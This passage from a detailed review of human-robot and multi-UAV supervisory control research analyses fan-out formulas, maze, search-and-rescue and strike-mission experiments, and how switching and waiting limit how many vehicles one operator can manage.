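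The **performance-based** method, from the three-robot study, uses average performance as well as times. It predicted three robots from the data for every team size except six, from which it predicted five. Crandall and Cummings judge it perhaps the closest on average, but a designer with data from only one team size could not know whether to trust the answer.

### Why an upper bound came out too low

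Micromanagement explains why small teams gave low predictions, but not why the original formula gave only 4.3 with eight robots. That result is partly due to how the researchers defined observed fan-out.

The formula NT/IT + 1 assumes that every robot is always either working or receiving attention, but the plateau can occur at a team size where robots also spend time waiting. In teams of six, each robot spent 43 per cent of its time waiting, yet these teams collected somewhat more objects than teams of four. Extra robots can therefore be useful even if they are idle for much of the mission.

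If we instead measure fan-out as the average number of active robots, the eight-robot team had a fan-out of 4.0, and the formula's prediction of 4.3 was about 8 per cent too high.

### Simulating the whole mission

The performance-based method could also predict scores for each team size. Its predictions followed the general trend of the actual scores, most closely when the data came from teams of six, but they peaked at too small a team size. Crandall and Cummings attribute this to the method's use of averages. An average interaction of 16 seconds could mean that every interaction takes 16 seconds, or that most take 10 and a few take 40, and the other robots would wait for very different lengths of time in the two cases.

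The method also assumed that scores would level off after the peak, since an operator can always leave surplus robots unused. But actual scores appeared to fall with more than six robots. In a later experiment with the same task, Crandall and Cummings found that people with eight robots sent more than six of them into the maze in the first minute. In the final minute they made many route changes to get robots out, often too late. Many operators evidently did not recognise that they had more robots than they could manage.

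To address both problems, Crandall and Cummings built a simulation that used the full range of recorded behaviour. It needed four kinds of data from the measured condition:

- how a robot's situation changes while the operator attends to it
- how it changes while the operator is busy elsewhere
- which robot the operator tends to choose next
- how long the operator takes to choose

The simulation randomly draws a choosing time from the records, then a robot, then the course of an interaction, and then what that robot does once the operator leaves it. It repeats these steps until the eight minutes are up, while the other robots continue their own sequences. Crandall and Cummings averaged 10,000 such runs for each prediction.

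The simulation reproduced the measured conditions fairly well. For example, when given data from two-robot teams, it matched the number of objects those teams collected to within the standard error. This checks the simulation's structure but is not a prediction, because the simulation used data from the same sessions.

Predictions for other team sizes followed the right trend but were slightly pessimistic, underestimating the number of objects collected and overestimating the number of robots lost. Errors were larger when the predicted team size was far from the measured one, especially when the data came from two-robot teams. With those data, the simulated operator handled robots the way people with two robots do, whatever the team size. The researchers also estimated that people with larger teams less often chose the robot that most needed help, a change that data from a small team cannot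 capture.

Crandall and Cummings suggest measuring several team sizes and estimating how behaviour changes between them. This would probably improve the predictions, but prediction is attractive because it reduces the need for such measurements. The experiment also measured the inputs and the outcomes on the same twelve people, so it tested predictions for new team sizes but not for new operators.

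### Predicting the effect of a new design

The next version of the model was instead tested on new operators but not on new team sizes. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, a 2009 paper with the same title as the 2008 report, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme ran the maze task with 64 people in four groups of sixteen. One group had the basic system. Another had software that suggested two possible cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75 per cent of the time. A third had robots that chose their own next goal if the operator left them idle for 15 seconds, and the last group had both aids.

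Each operator ran teams of 2, 4, 6 and 8 robots. Over the whole experiment, the number of objects collected again rose with team size up to six robots and did not differ significantly between six and eight. Losses again rose with team size. The earlier plateau was therefore not limited to the first twelve operators.

The researchers built a separate model for each team size from the basic group's data, then edited the data to represent each aid. For the city suggestions, they shortened map search time by about five seconds on average, an estimate from a separate trial. For the robots that chose their own goals, they cut each idle period off at 15 seconds and continued with a recorded sequence that followed a real goal assignment. They then scaled the predictions to remove the model's known errors for the basic system.

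The 24 predictions covered objects collected and robots lost for three new designs and four team sizes. Twenty-two of them fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval around the observed average.

| Design | Objects collected | Robots lost |
|---|---|---|
| City suggestions | All four predictions within the interval | All four within the interval |
| Robots choose goals | All four within the interval | Too low for small teams, and outside the interval for two robots |
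| Both aids | Too high at every size, and outside the interval for four robots | Too low at every size, but within the interval |

This is a better record than any of the fan-out formulas had, and none of the data for the basic model came from the three new groups. But with only sixteen people in each group, the intervals were fairly wide. The system with both aids differed significantly from the basic system in objects collected, but neither aid made a significant difference on its own, so a prediction that a single aid would change nothing might have passed many of the same checks.

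The model's errors for the system with both aids were all overestimates of performance. For small teams with robots that chose their own goals, the model predicted fewer losses than with the basic system, but losses rose. Crandall and colleagues suggest that operators put too much trust in these robots to leave the maze in time, though the increase was not statistically significant and they had no direct evidence of overtrust. The model could not represent such a change because it assumed that operators would treat the new robots as they had treated the old ones.

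### A change in who chooses the next robot

Crandall and Cummings tested that assumption more severely by using the model to advise operators which robot to attend to next. They sorted the robots' possible situations into five types, always gave the lowest priority to robots that were doing well, and let the ranking of the other four types change each minute. That left about 110 billion possible strategies for an eight-minute mission, so they used a search algorithm to find a good one. Its recommendations included sending few robots into the maze in the last three minutes. The model predicted that this strategy would greatly reduce losses in large teams and have only a small effect on the number of objects collected.

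Twelve people then ran teams of eight robots in three ways. They chose robots themselves, chose with the recommended robots highlighted, or pressed a button and took whichever robot the software selected. The automatic selection was the main test of the prediction, because people using it nearly always followed the recommended strategy.

With automatic selection, the model predicted that people would collect significantly more objects than they did. It also predicted that they would lose more than twice as many robots as they did, though this was just inside the confidence interval. Overall scores were no better with automatic selection than when people chose for themselves.

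Crandall and Cummings traced much of the error to interaction time. People took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction with automatic selection, roughly a tenth of the average interaction time in the 2007 experiment. When the researchers put the longer times into the model, both predictions fell well within the confidence intervals. This correction used times from the sessions the model was supposed to predict, so it identifies a source of the error but does not show that the error could have been avoided.

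Operators apparently spent the extra time working out what was happening to a robot they had not chosen. Operators in the earlier sessions had picked each robot themselves and usually had some idea of why it needed help, so data from those sessions could not have shown how long an interaction would take without that context.

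## Search-and-rescue experiments with 4, 8 and 12 robots

Operators in the maze experiments worked mainly from a map. In a real search they would also have to watch the robots' cameras, which takes attention even when every robot is moving well. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University added camera monitoring to the operator's task in experiments with teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots.

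### The simulator and the task

The experiments ran in USARSim, a simulator of urban search-and-rescue robots built on a commercial game engine. It reproduces camera video, laser scans and the physics of driving, and validation studies found that its robots behave much like real ones. *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* (Lewis and Sycara, 2011) describes the main experiment. Operators searched for victims spread evenly through a maze-like hall with many rooms, cluttered with chairs, desks, cabinets and bricks.

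The screen showed a small live picture from every robot. Selecting a robot enlarged its picture and let the operator pan and tilt its camera. A map filled in as the robots' laser scans arrived. The operator steered the robots by placing waypoints on the map or by driving one robot directly.

To mark a victim, the operator had to spot the person in a robot's video, find that robot on the map, work out which way the robot and its camera were pointing, and match the victim's surroundings to features on the map. A victim counted as found if the mark was within 2 metres of the true position.

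Forty-five paid participants, in three groups of 15, each worked with all three team sizes. One group did the whole job, while the other two did only part of it.

### Results by team size

*Asynchronous Displays for multi-UV Search Tasks* (Lewis, Wang and colleagues) reports the average number of victims found by participants who did the whole task. The last column is calculated from those figures.

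| Robots | Victims found | Victims found per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 0.88 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 0.39 |

Operators found 47 per cent more victims with eight robots than with four. With twelve robots, they found a third fewer than with eight, or about as many as with four. The area explored also peaked at eight robots, though less sharply. Operators reported a higher workload with each increase in team size on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate demands such as time pressure and effort.

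*Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) first reported this pattern. *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009) reported it again in nearly the same words and added results for the other two groups. The two papers probably describe the same full-task operators, so they should not count as independent replications.

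The fall at 12 robots is more informative than a plateau would have been. If people had parked four of the 12 robots and searched with the other eight, they would have found about seven victims, or 0.59 per robot. They found 0.39 per robot, so the extra robots must have made them worse at using the rest, probably because of switching and waiting. Task saturation is an unlikely cause, because people who only had to search found about twice as many victims with 12 robots in the same building.

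### How precisely the data locate the peak

Both papers describe the result as consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots, but it is equally consistent with a lower limit. Teams of eight robots did better than teams of four or twelve, and the experiment did not test sizes in between. If performance rises to a single peak and then falls, the best team size could be anywhere from 5 to 11.

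The peak also depends on the scoring. Operators marked victims less accurately as their teams grew, so requiring marks to be closer than 2 metres would probably reduce the scores of large teams most. In a related experiment with four robots, people found an average of 4.5 victims when a mark had to be within 2 metres, but only 2.7 when it had to be within 75 centimetres.

### Steering and searching as separate jobs

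The other two groups served to identify which part of the job limited the operator. If performance on one part changed with team size as it did on the whole job, while performance on the other part kept growing, the first part would be the bottleneck.

The exploration group had the same robots and controls as the full-task group, but their only instruction was to cover as much of the building as possible.

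The search group was harder to set up, because people who do not steer can only find the victims that the robots happen to pass. Lewis and Sycara considered three sources for the robots' paths:

- Software that planned its own paths would have kept the robots moving constantly and probably covered more ground than a person could.
- Paths recorded from the full-task group would have included stops wherever someone had marked a victim, which would have given the victims away.
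- Paths recorded from the exploration group had the usual pauses at waypoints but no such clues.

They used the third source and picked one representative recording for each team size. People in the search group moved the cameras and could pause individual robots to mark a victim.

*Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) reports that, with 12 robots, full-task operators found half as many victims as search-only operators. The search-only operators therefore found about nine or ten victims, well above the full-task group's best result with any team size. Search-only operators also marked victims more accurately and reported a lower workload. The full-task and exploration groups covered about the same area.

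Wang and colleagues concluded that navigation was the limiting factor. Operators did not explore noticeably more when the search task was removed, so steering alone used up their capacity. They found twice as many victims when they did not have to steer. Designers should therefore automate navigation first and leave people to identify the victims.

Another possible explanation for the equal coverage is that full-task operators put steering first and searched with whatever attention was left. This would still support automating navigation, but it would mean that the number of victims they missed depended on their priorities as well as on the difficulty of steering.

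The comparison does not rule out a limit on searching itself, because accuracy also fell with team size in the search group. Everyone in that group saw the same recorded paths for a given team size, so an unusually good or bad recording would have affected all 15 people.

### Live video and stored panoramas

With live video, a victim can pass through one robot's view while the operator is busy with another. The researchers therefore tried a display without live video. When a robot reached its last waypoint, it stopped and turned its camera to take a series of pictures, which the software joined into a panorama. An icon on the map marked the location of each panorama. Victims do not move in this task, so the operator could look through the panoramas at any time.

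*Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Video in Multi-Robot Search* (Velagapudi, Wang and colleagues, 2008) compared live video with panoramas for people controlling four robots. Lewis and colleagues report that 21 people took part and found about five victims with live video and four with panoramas, a statistically significant difference. But people switched between robots less often with panoramas. Those who switched more often tended to find more victims with live video, but not with panoramas.

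Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search*, suggested that controlling four robots had been too easy for the advantage of panoramas to show. With a larger team, the operator has more live pictures to watch, so panoramas should help more. To test this, they had a new group use panoramas with 4, 8 and 12 robots and compared its results with those of the full-task group from the main experiment.

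| Robots | Victims found with live video | Victims found with panoramas |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 5.50 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 4.71 |

The expected advantage did not appear. In *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009) concluded that the streaming-video and panorama groups were equally successful at finding victims. Lewis and colleagues describe live video as slightly better and give p < 0.028, but their reported F(1, 29) = 3.563 corresponds to a p of about 0.07. Reported workload did not differ between the displays.

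The papers' results on accuracy also differ. The 2009 paper and Lewis and Sycara found that people located victims more precisely with live video, whereas Lewis and colleagues found no difference in either panorama experiment.

The choice of display changes the apparent capacity, even though the simulated robots had the same capabilities in both cases. With live video, eight robots were clearly better than four. With panoramas, going from four robots to eight increased the number of victims found by only 0.14, so a designer looking for the plateau would put it at about four.

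At 12 robots the two displays gave almost identical results. This fits the conclusion that steering was the bottleneck, because operators had to place waypoints with either display. If watching live pictures had been the main problem with large teams, panoramas should have helped most at 12 robots. However, panoramas also added some work, because operators had to choose which angles each robot would photograph.

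### Two operators with 24 robots

The next experiments tested automated steering. Pairs of operators ran 24 robots in the same building, still 12 per person. In the manual condition, they placed waypoints as before. In the automatic condition, software chose paths through unexplored areas and shared them among nearby robots so that the robots would search different places. Operators still had to free robots that got stuck.

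The researchers also varied how the pairs divided the work. In some pairs, each person was assigned 12 robots, and in others the two people shared all 24. The experiment had 60 pairs, 15 for each of the four combinations of steering method and division of robots.

In *Teams Organization and Performance Analysis in Autonomous Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Lewis and Chien (2010) analysed the 30 pairs who shared their robots. Each pair trained for half an hour and then searched for 25 minutes.

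| Measure | Manual paths | Automatic paths |
|---|---|---|
| Victims found per pair | 12.33 | 15.86 |
| Area explored (square metres) | 638.89 | 729.69 |
| Average error in marking victims (metres) | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Times a victim passed unmarked | 43.07 | 69.71 |

With manual paths, pairs of operators abandoned an average of 7.66 robots after giving them one set of waypoints, and gave 4.26 no waypoints at all. If the 7.66 includes the 4.26, about 16 robots received more than one set of waypoints; otherwise, about 12 did. That is six to eight per person, close to the team size at which single operators had done best. This comparison is rough, because a robot given two sets of waypoints in 25 minutes could still have been idle most of the time.

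Automatic paths raised the number of victims found by 29 per cent. This supports the earlier conclusion about navigation, but the gain is much smaller than the doubling in the search-only group. Human paths may have given better camera angles, because people could choose where to go using the video, while the software relied on laser scans. The pairs also had to free stuck robots, which search-only operators did not.

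The area searched rose by 14 per cent, which would account for only about half of the gain in victims found. Wang, Lewis and Chien attribute the whole gain to the larger area, because the number of victims found per square metre did not differ significantly. Lewis and Sycara report that in the full experiment, the 60 pairs again found more victims with automatic paths, but the area searched did not differ significantly. Some of the improvement probably came from people having more time to watch the cameras.

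It is less clear whether sharing the robots helped. *Human Teams for Large Scale Multirobot Control* (Lee, Chien and colleagues, 2009) reports an earlier experiment with manual paths, in which pairs with 12 robots assigned to each person searched a larger area than pairs who shared, but found no more victims. Wang, Lewis and Chien found that, among pairs who shared, those who controlled all the robots jointly found more victims than those who split them up informally. However, 8 of the 11 joint pairs had automatic paths, compared with 3 of the 12 split pairs, which could explain much of the difference.

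### Missed victims when robots steer themselves

The last row of the table shows a drawback of automatic steering. Robots that kept moving brought more victims into view, but operators failed to mark more of them. Operators also took about 70 per cent longer to mark a victim after selecting the robot, apparently because they knew less about where the robot was.

Operators also missed many victims in later experiments in which one person supervised 12 self-steering robots. *Scalable Target Detection for Large Robot Teams* (Wang, Kolling and colleagues, 2011) compared live video with an "image queue", for which software selected still pictures that together covered as much new ground as possible. People using live video found an average of 9.10 victims and missed 9.34 that had appeared on camera. With the image queue, they found 8.51 and missed 7.48. The building held 100 victims and people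 explored only about a fifth of it, so many victims remained to be found.

In *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams* (2011), Brooks, Scerri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 people in 15-minute sessions, using software that also looked for likely victims. People again found about the same number of victims with either display (9.03 with live video and 8.73 with the queue) and missed fewer with the queue (7.17, against 8.67 with live video).

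Once the robots steered themselves, operators with live video missed about half of the victims that their robots had filmed, so watching the video had become a serious limit. Automating navigation can therefore put more robots in the building without a matching increase in the number of victims found, and a capacity measured with manual steering would not apply to such a design.

### Why these studies did not test the fan-out formula

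These studies measured operator capacity but did not test a prediction of it. The researchers cited fan-out as background but did not calculate it from measured neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), so the peak at eight robots can't show whether NT/IT + 1 would have been too high or too low.

In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis use the results to argue that output per robot falls smoothly as teams grow, instead of dropping abruptly at the fan-out threshold. They attribute this to people adjusting how long they spend with each robot and how long they leave it. Three team sizes are too few to establish the shape of the decline. Output per robot fell by 0.32 victims between four and eight robots and by 0.49 between eight and twelve, which could be a smooth curve or a sharp drop somewhere after eight.

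A proper test would also need a definition of neglect for this task. Suppose that entering a set of waypoints takes 15 seconds and keeps a robot moving for 105. The formula gives 105/15 + 1, or eight robots. But with live video, the robot may drive past a victim at any point in those 105 seconds, and the operator will miss the victim unless they are watching. The robot can therefore go unwatched for much less time than it can go unsteered. Stored pictures remove most of that difference, because the operator can look at them later. A prediction based only on how long robots keep moving would leave out the time spent watching, and would probably be too high for a search with live video.

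## Simulated multi-UAV missions and the time vehicles spend waiting

A ground robot that has to wait for its operator usually loses only time. An uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV) on a strike mission can miss the deadline for its target, or fly into range of air defences, while it waits. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the fan-out formula and calculated its effect using an experiment with four simulated aircraft. Including it reduced predicted capacity by 36 to 67 per cent. The experiment did not measure how many aircraft people could control, so this reduction does not show how far the original formula was from actual capacity.

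### Three kinds of waiting

Suppose two aircraft need new routes at about the same time. The operator spends 40 seconds on the first, understanding the problem, choosing a route and entering it. Meanwhile, the first aircraft waits for the operator to complete this interaction, and the second waits in a queue. Later, the operator is free but fails to notice that a third aircraft has been circling its target for two minutes, ready to fire. Cummings and Mitchell attribute this last kind of waiting to a loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

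A vehicle in a queue waits only until the operator finishes the tasks ahead of it, but a vehicle with an unnoticed problem can wait for seconds or for many minutes. Operators can lose awareness when they have too much to do, or so little that they become bored or complacent. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, point out that gradual faults are harder to catch than sudden ones. For example, a slightly miscalibrated gyroscope can take a vehicle far off course before anyone notices.

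### Adding the waits to the formula

Waiting during an interaction is already part of IT, so adding it again would count it twice. That leaves the other two kinds:

WT = time in queues + time unnoticed

Cummings and Mitchell treat this as extra interaction time, because the vehicle should have been receiving attention throughout. Each vehicle then takes up IT + WT instead of IT, and the original formula becomes

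FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

The original formula gives five robots for a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 seconds. If each robot also waits 15 seconds for the operator, the new formula gives 60/(15 + 15) + 1, or three robots.

This step is easier to justify for unnoticed waits than for queues. Cummings and Mitchell describe unnoticed waits as periods when the operator was not engaged in any other task, so no vehicle benefited from that time. In a queue, the operator is working on another aircraft, and the formula already counts that work as the other aircraft's interaction time. It would count the 40 seconds in the example above twice, as interaction time for the first aircraft and as waiting time for the second. When queues are long, the formula therefore overstates how much of the operator's time each vehicle uses. Queues were a small part of the waiting in this experiment,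 so the double counting probably had little effect on the result.

### A strike mission with four aircraft

Twelve people took part. Nine were serving officers or officer cadets and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated military UAVs. Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft that had to destroy a set of targets in an enemy's air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes without help, but the operator had to arm and fire weapons within set time windows, schedule damage checks, keep the aircraft away from threats and answer questions from a simulated commander.

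Unexpected events, such as a new target or a system failure, forced the operator to change the plan. Each operator completed one 30-minute session with 7 of these events and another with 13. The simulation ran several times faster than real time.

Three people used each of four levels of decision support:

- **Manual** support was a text table of the schedule, with the next expected action for each aircraft.
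- **Passive** support turned the same information into a coloured timeline.
- **Active** support added warnings of periods when several aircraft would need the operator at once, and recommended changes to the schedule.
- **Superactive** support used the plain timeline, but the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

The average waits below appear to be session totals. Cummings and Mitchell give the shares for unnoticed waiting, and Mitchell and colleagues give the shares for queues. The interaction shares are the remainder.

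| Kind of waiting | Mean | Standard deviation | Share with 7 events | Share with 13 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During an interaction | 81.5 s | 57.6 s | 32% | 17% |
| In a queue | 35.0 s | 43.4 s | 5% | 11% |
| Unnoticed | 263.7 s | 239.7 s | 63% | 72% |

Unnoticed waits were less frequent than the other two kinds, but each lasted much longer. One overloaded operator left an aircraft circling for more than seven minutes, and it missed its three remaining targets. Queueing and unnoticed waiting both increased significantly with more replanning, but the increase in the unnoticed share, from 63 to 72 per cent, was not statistically significant.

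The large share attributed to lost awareness depends partly on how the researchers classified the waits. Mitchell and colleagues reconstructed each session from mouse clicks, aircraft positions, screenshots and an observer's notes. They counted a wait as interaction if the operator was attending to that aircraft, and as queueing if the operator was busy with another aircraft and moved on promptly afterwards. They counted all other waits as lost awareness. Some operators coped with overload by giving up on one aircraft to concentrate on the rest, and these rules could classify the abandoned aircraft's waits as lost awareness even though the operator had not forgotten it.

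The researchers also added 30 seconds of notional waiting time for every missed target and 45 seconds for every missed damage check. Across the sessions, unnoticed waiting had a strong negative correlation with the mission score (−0.89), compared with −0.59 for queueing and −0.26 for waiting during interactions. Since a missed target both lowered the score and added waiting time, part of the correlation probably comes from the scoring rules.

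### Why recommendations led operators to fixate on the schedule

With 13 replanning events, active support produced the longest total waits and the lowest scores, although the researchers had expected it to keep operators involved and aware.

The timeline showed up to 15 minutes ahead, and the software highlighted future bottlenecks by muting the colours of everything else. Operators responded by trying to perfect the whole schedule. Each recommendation dealt with one conflict but could create another, so operators who followed one were often given more. While they worked on problems ten minutes ahead, they neglected aircraft that needed immediate attention.

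The main tool for changing the schedule made this worse. Operators could ask to move a target's deadline, and a request was almost certain to succeed 15 minutes before the deadline but had no chance just before it. Operators kept asking until the last moment, probably because they overestimated small chances of approval. They also rarely considered that delaying one target would usually change the aircraft's arrival time at all its later targets.

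Operators with active or passive support tended to watch the timeline and ignore the map on the other screen. Some sent aircraft straight through threat areas. Others tried to fire because the timeline showed an open firing window, but the aircraft was circling a different target. The manual group had to compare times in the table with a clock on the map screen, so they looked at both screens regularly. They also used deadline requests only for targets they were about to miss.

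These observations give a plausible mechanism, but they come from three people per group. The active group scored significantly worse than the superactive group in the busy sessions, but the groups did not differ significantly in the quieter ones.

Superactive support reduced waiting the most, but operators sometimes let the software attack targets that headquarters had removed from the list. Across all groups there were eight such mistakes, seven in the busy sessions. They seemed more common with manual and superactive support, but there were too few to establish a difference. In the wait-time formula, such an attack would appear only as the time the aircraft spent on it, even if it had destroyed a friendly target.

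### What the 36 to 67 per cent figure measures

Cummings and Mitchell put the times from the 13-event sessions into both formulas. With superactive support, the new formula's prediction was 36 per cent lower than the original's. The largest reduction across the four kinds of support was 67 per cent.

In an invented example with a neglect time of 240 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the original formula gives nine aircraft. Adding 20 seconds of waiting lowers this by 36 per cent, to 5.8. Adding 90 seconds instead lowers it by 67 per cent, to three.

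Waiting time can't be negative and appears only in the denominator, so it was certain before the experiment that the new formula would not predict a higher fan-out than the original. The experiment showed how much the two predictions differed for these operators and this mission. It could not show which was more accurate, because every operator always had four aircraft.

Operators with active support visibly struggled with their four aircraft, and Cummings and Mitchell note that the new formula's predictions reflected this while the original ones did not. But we can't tell from three people struggling with four aircraft whether they would have done better with three, or whether more practice with the scheduling tool would have solved the problem.

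Cummings and Mitchell say the formula is meant to set a more conservative upper limit than the original, not to predict exactly how many vehicles a person could control. Even that limit is doubtful as a general rule, since in Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment the formula gave fewer than two robots when the observed fan-out was four to six. Mitchell and colleagues go further and conclude that lost awareness limits the number of vehicles however autonomous they are. An experiment with a fixed number of aircraft can't establish this, though it may well be true.

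The percentages also apply to a particular workload. Both formulas use averages, but waiting was uneven. In the busy sessions with active support, most of the queueing came from a few large queues late in the mission, when several difficult replans arrived together. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) later adapted the fan-out approach into a dynamic model for predicting workload during supervisory control.

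### Models of attention with one and two aircraft

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) varied the number of aircraft and compared the results with predictions. Pilots flew one mission with a single UAV and another with two, and each UAV had its own screen and joystick. The abstract gives the number of pilots as 24, but the description of the method gives 36, which agrees with the statistics.

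Each mission had ten legs. On every leg the pilot flew to a known target and described it, searched the camera image for a camouflaged target on the way, and watched four gauges for system failures. A third of the pilots did all this manually, using only visual displays. Another third heard instructions and failure alarms instead of reading them, and the rest had an autopilot.

| Support | Hidden targets found, one UAV | Hidden targets found, two UAVs | Failures detected, one UAV | Failures detected, two UAVs |
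|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Sound | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

Pilots did the main task, keeping to their course and describing the known targets, about as well with two aircraft as with one. With two aircraft, they did worse at searching for hidden targets. The time they took to notice failures also rose from about 7 to 11 seconds without support, but hardly changed with audible alarms.

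When flying one UAV, pilots without support found 76 per cent of the hidden targets that came into the camera's view, compared with 52 per cent when flying two. Poor steering, which kept some targets out of view, therefore does not explain the effect of the second aircraft.

A second aircraft can lower the detection rate and still increase the number of targets found. Assuming each aircraft passed ten hidden targets, pilots without support found 5.7 targets with one UAV and 8.0 with two, while pilots with the autopilot found 9.2 and 15.8. Whether two aircraft are too many therefore depends on whether the mission requires a high detection rate or a large number of detections.

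Wickens and colleagues compared the results with three theories of how people combine tasks:

- In **single-channel** theory, people handle one task at a time, so two tasks take as long as the sum of their separate times.
- In **single-resource** theory, all tasks draw on one pool of mental capacity, and performance falls as their total demand rises.
- In **multiple-resource** theory, some tasks draw on separate pools. Listening for an alarm, for example, interferes less with a visual search than watching a gauge does.

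When tasks arose on both screens at once, pilots usually took longer than the combined time for doing each task alone, apparently because they lost time switching between them. But with audible alarms, they dealt with a target on one screen and a failure on the other in less than the combined time, so they must have overlapped some of the work. There were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

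Strict single-channel theory also predicts that if a second task arrives one second earlier, while the pilot is still busy with the first, the response to it will take one second longer. The researchers found no such relationship. Pilots finished the first task faster when the second arrived soon after it, perhaps because they worked harder.

For single-resource theory, the researchers scored the demand of each task and added up the scores in each of the six conditions. The totals correlated closely with how often pilots asked to see or hear their instructions again (0.96) and with how many hidden targets they found (0.93). Correlations were much weaker for the detection rate for failures (0.49) and the time taken to detect them (0.18), because the scores did not distinguish between sight and sound. Correlations across only six conditions are weak evidence, and they can show that the model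 ranked the conditions correctly without showing that it predicted the actual levels of performance.

Wickens and colleagues concluded that each theory explained part of the data and that a valid model would need elements of all three. The fan-out formula, NT/IT + 1, assumes a single channel with no switching cost, so its predictions would be too high if operators lose time in switching and too low if they can overlap tasks. The study did not calculate fan-out, and its maximum of two aircraft was too low to measure the capacity of the pilots who had the autopilot.

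### From four aircraft to twelve missiles

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested people with one, two and four UAVs. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the study, it compared manual control with two kinds of automation: management by consent, in which the software proposed an action and waited for approval, and management by exception, in which it acted unless the operator stopped it. Performance with manual control fell sharply as the number of UAVs rose, and management by consent gave the best performance and situation awareness.

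This appears to conflict with the strike experiment, where software that acted unless vetoed (management by exception) did best and software that made recommendations did worst. One reason may be that people do not always use automation as its designers intended. In a follow-up by Ruff's group with two or four UAVs, there was at first no significant difference between the two kinds of automation. Operators using management by exception tended to carry out the recommended action themselves before the software could. Performance was again worse with four aircraft than with two. With four, giving operators less time to intervene increased their workload and worsened performance.

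Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre compared the performance of 24 participants from the US Air Force Academy with three and five UAVs, and found that it was significantly worse with five. Like Ruff's group, they measured the effect of adding aircraft but did not test the fan-out formula.

The highest number comes from Cummings and Guerlain (2007), who studied Tomahawk missiles that an operator could redirect in flight. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) report in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* that people could control up to 12 of them. The missiles flew and navigated without help, so the operator only had to manage the mission, with software that proposed actions for approval. They were also fast and did not come back, which left the operator little time or fuel to intervene. This experimental result applies to that division of labour and would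 be a poor guide to how many aircraft a person could steer around threats, bring back to base and send out again.

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared the maximum number of vehicles per operator across studies and found that it tended to rise with the level of automation. Some of these maximums depend heavily on what the researchers in each study chose to test.

| Study | Numbers tested | Maximum in the review |
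|---|---|---|
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, no support | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Dixon, Wickens and Chang, autopilot or alarms | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Ruff and colleagues | 1, 2 and 4 | 4 |
| Dunlap | 4, 6 and 8 | 4 |
| Cummings and Mitchell, with a later cost model | 4 | 5 |

In the second and third rows, the maximum is the largest number tested. In the last row it is higher than the number tested because it comes from a model. Only Dunlap's figure is below the largest number tested with automation, and it was the limit chosen for the final design. Operators in that study had become so used to the software making correct proposals that they approved more attacks on objects that were not targets.

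The review acknowledges that most of the studies lacked measurable standards of performance and that expert observers generally judged whether an operator was coping. It also assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to experiments not designed to answer its question. The trend is plausible, since an operator who does not have to navigate has more time for other work, but the individual maximums are not comparable measurements of fan-out.

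### Predicting capacity from mission costs

In *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, Cummings, Nehme and Crandall asked how many vehicles would minimize a mission's total penalty, rather than how many would fit into an operator's time. The penalties included fuel use, missed targets and delays from slow or inefficient human decisions. The researchers searched for low-penalty plans with simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a plan and accepts some that make it worse early on to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre solution.

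The model produced one cost curve for a perfect operator and another for a realistic one, whose slow decisions, poor communication and mental overload caused delays. The difference between the curves is the cost of human limitations. The model predicted that the best number of aircraft was between two and four, and that performance would be significantly worse beyond about five.

This approach can account for costs and benefits that NT/IT + 1 leaves out. An extra aircraft may reach a target that the others would miss, but it also burns fuel and competes for the operator's attention. The best number of aircraft therefore depends on what each aircraft and each missed target cost, and it can change even when the operator's ability does not. Suppose that an operator misses four targets with three aircraft and two with five, and that each missed target costs 10 units. If each aircraft costs 8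 units to fly, five aircraft are cheaper, at 60 units against 64. If each costs 12, three are cheaper, at 76 against 80.

The cost model used data from people in a simulator, so it had a better empirical basis than a purely theoretical limit. However, the published range of two to four aircraft is a prediction, and the review reports no measured costs for people flying different numbers of aircraft on the same mission. The strike experiment used four aircraft, which is within that range, but an experiment with only four could not show that costs rise beyond five.

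## How switching and waiting reduce the number of robots an operator can run

In the formula NT/IT + 1, each interaction is a single block of time that starts on schedule. In practice, an operator turning to a robot must first work out what it was doing, while other robots may stop and wait. In the example with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15, a few seconds of reorientation reduces the number of robots the operator can run from five to four. Irregular timing alone has nearly as large an effect.

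### The four parts of an interaction

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts:

- choosing a robot, which means checking the whole team and deciding which robot needs help next
- recovering its context, which means recalling its goal and finding out what has gone wrong
- solving the problem and planning what the robot should do
- giving the command with a mouse, joystick or other device

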